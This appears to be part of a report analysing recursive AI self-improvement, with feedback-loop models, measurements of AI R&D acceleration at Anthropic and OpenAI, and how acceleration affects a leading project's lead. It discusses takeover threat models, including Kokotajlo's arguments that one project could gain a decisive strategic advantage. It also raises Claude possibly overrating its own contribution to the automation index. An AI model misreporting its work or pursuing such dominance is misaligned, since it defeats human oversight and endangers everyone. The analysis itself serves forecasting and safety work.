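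Past software progress may have depended on growing compute in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others (2025) that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until the company gets more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because growing compute made those algorithms useful. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for different algorithms.

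Cunningham and others provide a little direct evidence on what more AI labour achieves. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to spending on human labour declined much less. The agents' results came from a single run, and these agents can't yet do everything a researcher does. Still, if an AI workforce stopped finding improvements, the loop would end well before software reached any physical limit.

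Training time is another possible obstacle. If a new model takes three months to train, the AI doing the research can't get better every 11 days by retraining alone. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could split a 30-fold gain between a training run that takes a third of the time and a model with ten times the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and the results hardly changed. This result supports the forecast only if training can keep getting shorter. If it can't, Ord's point about fixed generation times applies, and progress may be very fast but can't keep accelerating without limit.

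### Measuring the feedback directly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by focusing on the strength of the whole feedback loop. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, and full automation doesn't guarantee it.

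They express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. With A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the rate at which it improves and C for AI capabilities, the condition is:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for the next ones, including the growing difficulty of finding them. The product is the effect through AI, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds new algorithms faster. The sum has to exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up, because when algorithms are 1% better, their yearly improvement must also be 1% larger just to keep the same growth rate.

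This is the same test as r > 1 in different notation. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the direct effect is 0.75 and the effect through AI is 0.3, which add up to 1.05.

But the two groups use "intelligence explosion" differently. Forethought uses it for very rapid progress from a feedback loop, with no particular threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The toy model with the eight-month endpoint would meet the second definition, but no run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation would, because they limit how far software can improve. Someone who thinks an explosion in this strict sense is very unlikely may still expect ten years of progress in one year.

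To estimate whether the condition holds today, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The second is the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at about 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The third is how much one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, and it would have to be above 1/6.5, or more than about 15%.

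They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. The staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower.

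The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each extra point to grow as AI improves.

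An acceleration could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up work with results that are quick to check, such as making code run faster, than work such as designing a new kind of model. Suppose running an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole system becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of speedup a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. If skills in other fields depend on data that is hard to get, they might improve much more slowly than the skills useful for AI research. The leader would then have AI that is remarkably good at AI research but might not be much better at strategy or engineering.

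### The slower loops through chips

Software is one of three feedback loops that Forethought describes. AI could also design better chips, and AI and robots could build more of them. These loops start later and have the longer delays described in the previous section. Even if a new chip design goes into production within weeks, the new chips take perhaps a year to match the existing stock. AI might shorten all these delays as it improves.

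The chip loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration once they start. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r is about 4 for chip technology. They argue that it is above 1 for chip production, because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and the extra robots can also help improve robot designs. When several loops run at once, their values of r add up. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, the estimated chance of acceleration rises from about 50% for software alone to 75% with chip technology and 90% with chip production as well. These chances are not independent, because all three loops would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

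There is also more room for progress. Forethought estimates that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology by another 6 and chip production by another 5 using energy available on Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy could allow chip production to add 9 more.

In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, progress accelerates only as AI and robots expand chip production, because better software and chip technology together aren't enough. It starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the "rapid" scenario, software alone improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making, so there is no noticeable pause before the feedback loops in chip technology and chip production start to drive progress.

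In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly but slows down after about three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold gain in effective compute that is roughly as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This assumption is not especially pessimistic, since on Davidson and Houlden's median inputs software progress begins to slow after about two orders of magnitude, though it can still make substantial gains while slowing. The second premise would be true in this scenario only while software was improving rapidly. Any further acceleration would have to wait for better chips and new factories, and would start somewhat slowly.

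## How the start of the acceleration would be recognised

A leader can use a window, and rivals can respond, only if they know that progress has begun to accelerate. AI speeds up AI progress by writing code, which helps researchers finish projects sooner, which makes the next model better than it would otherwise have been. The early effects are easy to count, but they can grow enormously without improving the next model much. A faster rise in capability is what matters, but it takes months to measure and can have causes other than AI.

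Inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill observe that some people use it as soon as AI helps to improve AI at all, while others reserve it for AI that needs no human help. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in the first sense but not in the second.

### Code and productivity

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The share of code written by AI is an even weaker signal of acceleration, since it can rise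 when AI types what engineers would have typed anyway, and it can't rise much further once it nears 100%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what the eightfold rise implies about research speed. If coding took up half of engineers' time and each piece of code still needed as much planning and discussion as before, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has also taken over some of the other work, or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

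Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save the company four years.

Staff surveys have the same problem. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median estimate of 130 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating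 such effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the true figure as a key point of disagreement between forecasters. Its author doubts the fourfold gain but would expect powerful AI much sooner if someone confirmed it.

### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

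To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The index will be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution, and a new version of Claude might change the ratings even if the work stayed the same.

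Making 26% of the work instant and leaving the rest unchanged would speed up research by a factor of only 1.35, on the simple formula for partial automation. The increase since February is more striking than the 26% itself. If the share kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in early 2028, though the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate than the first ones.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many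 researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show how AI could do nearly all the hours of work on a project without producing a result that researchers would accept.

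Anthropic tried to measure research judgement separately. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

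### Easy gains and lasting acceleration

AI can also improve AI systems on its own without causing a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly but can't reach above a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

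λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can find only 40% of the improvements, but find them five times as fast as people do for the same money. If people's rate of finding improvements, r_H, is 1 per million dollars, the first $200,000 finds 25% of all the improvements if spent on agents and 18% if spent on people. With $1 million, agents find 40% and people find 63%. The best plan is to spend roughly the first $200,000 on agents and the rest on people.

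In the model, each generation of agents moves the research frontier forward once, and then progress returns to its old rate from a better starting point. Another jump comes when a new generation can reach higher. An observer who saw only the first stage might conclude that research had permanently sped up, and if new models appear every few months, the jumps might look like smooth acceleration. Agents would sustain the acceleration without people only if the improvement each generation made to the next kept getting larger.

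The records of the NanoGPT training competition fit this picture fairly well. Muon, a training method invented by people, cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. AI systems replaced slow code with faster standard routines in one contribution and merged two operations in another, saving about 1.2% and 0.9% respectively.

METR compared what such gains cost when people and AI agents make them, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It estimated from interviews and an AI model's assessments that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the project's March 2026 version. For each model, METR estimated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people would achieve equal gains. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about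 $250,000 for all the human work on the project. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%.

Anthropic's own test produced very different results. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. On the apple-picking model, that could explain much of the difference, since volunteers had already spent almost two years improving the NanoGPT code that METR used.

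METR's comparison left out the models released since Opus 4.8, which may do much better. It also covered only agents working alone, whereas AI companies mostly use them together with researchers. The apple-picking model also leaves out this collaboration. An agent that finds nothing original may still speed up progress by saving a good researcher weeks of debugging.

### Longer tasks and a steady index

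A rise in capability is closer to what the leader needs to know. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the system completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

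A system with a long horizon can still do a lot of unreliable work, so METR also publishes the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that this length is always much shorter. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, where success is easy to check, so a system might do very well on them and still be poor at choosing what to research.

The more immediate problem is that METR is running out of hard enough tasks. It could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Starting from 16 hours, a four-month doubling time would bring the horizon to 64 hours in eight months, and a two-month doubling time would bring it to 256. The existing tasks couldn't distinguish the two, so a late acceleration could begin without showing up in this measure.

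A general index does not rely on one type of task. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the trend for models without step-by-step reasoning is 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and that METR's time horizons accelerated by less in October 2024. Both accelerations came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing hardly any of Anthropic's code, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

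A real acceleration might take a while to show. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for individual models from 2024 and early 2025 are about three to five points wide. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the extra progress would take roughly two and a half to four months to exceed that width. With a tenfold acceleration, it would take about two weeks at most, if new models were released and tested that often. A sharp acceleration is easier to recognise than a mild one, but it leaves less time to act once it is recognised.

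### A doubling caused by AI

The stricter test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks examining the company's data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They compared the recent pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

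| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Epoch's steady trend is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. A company that started behind can speed up without making the best score rise faster, and Epoch's data list models by release date, which leaves out systems still in private use.

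The cause is even harder to work out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap. The reported twelvefold gain in individual productivity is also compatible with a doubling of overall progress, since faster staff may still have to wait for experiments or spend time on less valuable work.

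Anthropic has changed its own assessment within a few months. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed the factor-of-two threshold.

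On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Relying on forecasts lets a company react sooner than if it waited for a clear doubling in past results, but it may be wrong about whether the acceleration will continue.

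### When AI might do the research alone

A twofold acceleration is still far from AI doing all AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. According to Brinsa, his first concern was AI's growing role in developing its successors. His colleague Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In a paper that the magazine Exame reported on in September, 22 researchers drew on tentative extrapolations that suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

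Others read the evidence differently. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) finds no improvement on the real research tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published earlier that year, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. But the panel took the term to mean AI better than top professionals in nearly every desk job, which could come long after AI automates its own research.

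METR's assessment has weakened the claim that AI is barely affecting the pace of AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The blogger says a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away.

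That extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to choose research directions about as easily as it learned to write code. Anthropic considers this plausible, and argues that most progress comes from many small improvements anyway. It also admits that choosing directions might require a new kind of model. The assessment doesn't resolve the question, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, which someone still has to specify.

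### Who would know first

Laboratory staff have the earliest evidence because they use models that nobody outside can test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR included them in its analysis. According to thezvi, the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. In 2025, researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought companies' best internal models were usually only one release ahead. Davidson told Transformer that this might change once AI drove most research, because companies would then gain more by keeping their best models to themselves.

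Even insiders can disagree about what they see. Anthropic's private estimate ranged from below the company's own threshold to above it, and the METR staff who examined the data reached different conclusions, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. But insiders can run new tests and look at results every day, while everyone else has to wait for a report.

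Governments might notice next, though they largely depend on what companies tell them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that an expert workshop concluded automated AI research could cause major strategic surprise. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outside evaluators could also narrow the gap between what companies know and what outsiders know, but only if companies give them access and let them explain what they find. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

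Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended these cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had probably accelerated, without learning how.

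The public saw METR's estimate in November 2026, about thirteen months after the faster trend began. A three-month window could have opened and closed in that time. Outsiders can watch for indirect signs, such as the price of computing power, which Todd would expect to rise if AI software were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips. Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, expected progress to become harder to follow from outside while AI was automating AI research, and to become obvious to everyone only when AI began to automate the rest of the economy.

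## What acceleration does to a lead

An acceleration could turn a small lead into a large capability gap, as the third premise requires. It could also let rivals catch up in weeks where it once took them a year. The outcome depends largely on how much of the leader's progress its rivals share. Kokotajlo missed this point in 2019 and corrected it later.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that even so, one project might become able to take over the world.

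Kokotajlo began by estimating what a 30-year lead was worth in war. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's wins about 90% of the time. He applied the same scale to countries and guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

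If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes between about 16 weeks and three years. A lead of that length should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and such leads are fairly common among technology projects. The leader wouldn't have to out-research the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial inventions at home, but Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets much better than a whole economy. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

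The 30-year figure is shaky. It comes from comparing great powers, each already a sizeable part of the world. A company that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources might need a much longer lead. The German army of 1939 would also have struggled to find enough fuel for its tanks in 1910.

Kokotajlo's illustration also has an arithmetic problem. The leading project starts a year ahead and loses half of that to spies, sales and leaks. He says the remaining six months would equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to run at least 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to match the 30 years he started from.

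### Ideas and time

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself and withdrew the argument in 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a stock of private ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. If every project gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If every project speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead, a tenth of its earlier lead.

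The 2019 argument assumed that a lead of up to three years in today's slower world would be just as long once progress had sped up. But a three-year lead amounts to 300 ideas at a pace of 100 ideas a year, and 3,000 at a pace of 1,000. Kokotajlo's review concludes that, for a project contributing only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

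The clock-time lead stays the same if each project advances only by its own work along the same path. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The first car is 30 metres ahead at 10 metres a second and 90 metres ahead at 30 metres a second, but its lead is still three seconds. The gap is roughly the lead multiplied by the pace, so when the pace rises, either the gap grows or the lead shrinks.

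Discoveries that everyone can use help the leader and its rivals equally. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Its lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but becomes much shorter when measured in time.

Public discoveries reach both projects, so they don't change the gap in ideas between them. If a project's own research speeds up in proportion to the ideas it has, and the private share of the leader's progress, p, stays constant, then an m-fold rise in the pace of progress multiplies the gap in ideas by m^p and the lead in clock time by m^(p−1). The table shows what a tenfold rise in pace does to a lead of one year and 100 ideas.

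| Private share of the leader's progress | Gap after the speed-up | Clock-time lead after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 ideas | 37 days |
| 10% | 126 ideas | 46 days |
| 30% | 200 ideas | 73 days |
| 50% | 316 ideas | 115 days |
| 100% | 1,000 ideas | 1 year |

Kokotajlo still thought that one company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But under the formula, with a private share of 30%, a tenfold rise in pace only doubles a stock of 300 ideas to 600, a fifth of the 3,000 needed in the original argument. The company's private share could be higher than 30%, though, if its rivals also kept their research secret and there was less public progress. With a private share of 50% and a hundredfold rise in pace, 300 ideas would grow to 3,000.

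One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might. He had assumed that the clock-time lead needed to dominate gets shorter as progress speeds up, and had guessed by how much. If it shortens in exact proportion to the pace, 100 private ideas are worth as much in a conflict after the acceleration as before it, but rivals will have those ideas in five weeks instead of a year.

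Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which speed up less than AI research does, so a leader might be able to hoard more ideas than in earlier technological races. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He felt comfortable saying only that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

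### Shared progress, then private progress

Kokotajlo was writing about a takeoff that stays soft throughout. In a hybrid takeoff, the share of progress that stays private might change. During the gradual phase, human researchers publish papers, change employers and build on the same open software, so much of what one company learns soon reaches the others. In this phase, faster progress should shorten clock-time leads. Once AI does most of the research, new ideas come mainly from AI systems in each company's own data centres. Those systems' ideas don't spread through conferences or job changes. Clock-time leads should then stop shrinking, and the capability gap should grow as progress speeds up.

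Suppose a leader starts with a one-year lead and 100 private ideas. In the gradual phase, the pace of progress rises tenfold and 10% of progress is private, which leaves the leader 46 days and 126 ideas ahead. In the late acceleration, the pace rises tenfold again, but now all progress is private. The leader ends still 46 days ahead, with 1,260 private ideas.

This is an inference from Kokotajlo's model, and it could be wrong at either stage. AI companies may already keep so much of their research secret that the gradual phase does little to shorten leads. In the late phase, rivals might share the leader's progress by stealing or renting its AI. The leader's and follower's AI workforces might also take different paths, so that the follower finds a shortcut or gets stuck where the leader did not.

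### How long today's leads are

We can compare the first half of the inference with the record of the gradual phase so far. Epoch AI calculated how long each leading model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026, including Claude 3 Opus, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

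Leads have become much shorter as progress has sped up, but the acceleration explains only part of this. If GPT-4's lead had been a fixed stock of private ideas, the 90% acceleration of April 2024 would have cut it from 352 days to about 185, not to seven weeks. Most of the drop probably came from other companies catching up with OpenAI in money, chips and skill.

Seven weeks also understates how far ahead the leading company is, because the list counts models and a company often overtakes its own. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and together they kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days, until March 2025. On Epoch's scores, Google took 103 days to match GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI then took 23 days to match Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days.

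In these examples, the leading company's clock-time lead is between three and fifteen weeks. The small differences in score don't mean much, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 158 to 170. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The leads are also measured between public release dates, so a company privately using a much better model would be further ahead than these figures.

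The United States' lead over China is longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured, for each day, how much time had passed since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to late 2025, China was seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The gap is similar in Epoch's later scores for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released that May, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

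Estimates of the lead depend on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. On the results DeepSeek reported, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and kept one, a software engineering test, private. DeepSeek's model scored 34 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on that test but only three points below it on a set of competition maths problems.

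CAISI also measures the capability gap directly, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a typical task. If American and Chinese progress both doubled in speed tomorrow and neither side learned from the other, the lead would still be eight months, but the leading American model would eventually have about 150 times the odds of its Chinese rival.

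A lead measured as a percentage of test performance is harder to interpret. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. That may reflect real catching up, but such a gap also closes when both sides approach full marks. It also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising.

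A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a field that matters for a decisive action. AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July 2026 and had fallen to ninth by September. But even in July, it performed significantly below the best recent models in the cyber tests described in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A general index could easily miss what one reader of Kokotajlo's review called a "tall" advantage, an overwhelming lead in one important capability, as opposed to a "broad" advantage across many.

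The American lead may now be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the usual Chinese lag at three to six months and reported that it could reach nine. Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones. Both changes reduce how much progress the two sides share, which should help the leader keep its lead under Kokotajlo's model.

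The longer history of the US–China lead fits the model only loosely. In May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, China was 14 months behind, though the best American model could have been only about five points better on Epoch's index. Two years later, China was about six months behind and eight points lower. This shorter lead and larger gap match what the middle rows of the table predict for partly shared progress. But the earlier lead was 14 months mostly because no one improved much on GPT-4 in its first year, and two dates are too few to establish a trend.

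There is even less evidence for the second half of the inference. METR found a larger speed-up at Anthropic than across all developers, as might happen if progress were largely private. But METR also gave other explanations, and a doubling is small compared with the accelerations in the forecasts.

### How large the gap becomes

If a rival follows the leader along the same path, L months behind, the gap between them at any moment is whatever the leader has gained in the last L months. Suppose an acceleration raises effective compute by B orders of magnitude at an even pace over D months, and leave aside the ordinary progress before and after it. The largest gap is then:

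largest gap = B × min(L, D)/D

The term min(L, D) is the smaller of the lead and the duration of the acceleration. If the lead is longer, the leader finishes accelerating before the rival starts, and the gap reaches the full B orders of magnitude.

If the leader gains six orders of magnitude over 12 months, it gains half an order of magnitude a month. A three-month lead is then a gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold, and a 12-month lead is a gap of six, or a millionfold. Six orders of magnitude in a year is a steep acceleration, though Davidson and Houlden's simulation gave about a 20% chance of ten.

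In the three-month case, the gap grows for three months, stays at its full size until the leader's acceleration ends in month 12, and closes by month 15. In the 12-month case, the gap peaks in month 12, then shrinks until it closes in month 24. The next table adds a seven-week lead, like that of a typical leading model, and a seven-month lead, like that of the United States over China. It also includes a case where the same six orders of magnitude arrive in only four months.

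| Clock-time lead | Largest gap, 12-month acceleration | Time with at least a tenfold gap | Largest gap, 4-month acceleration | Time with at least a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 6-fold | none | 260-fold | 4 months |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 11 months | 32,000-fold | 6 months |
| 7 months | 3,200-fold | 15 months | 1,000,000-fold | 10 months |
| 12 months | 1,000,000-fold | 20 months | 1,000,000-fold | 15 months |

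A company with a seven-week lead would gain little from the 12-month acceleration. Its sixfold gap would equal roughly ten months of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. With a seven-month lead, the gap would equal three and a half years of progress, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the best models of autumn 2026. The acceleration could therefore leave two American companies fairly close together but both far ahead of every Chinese company.

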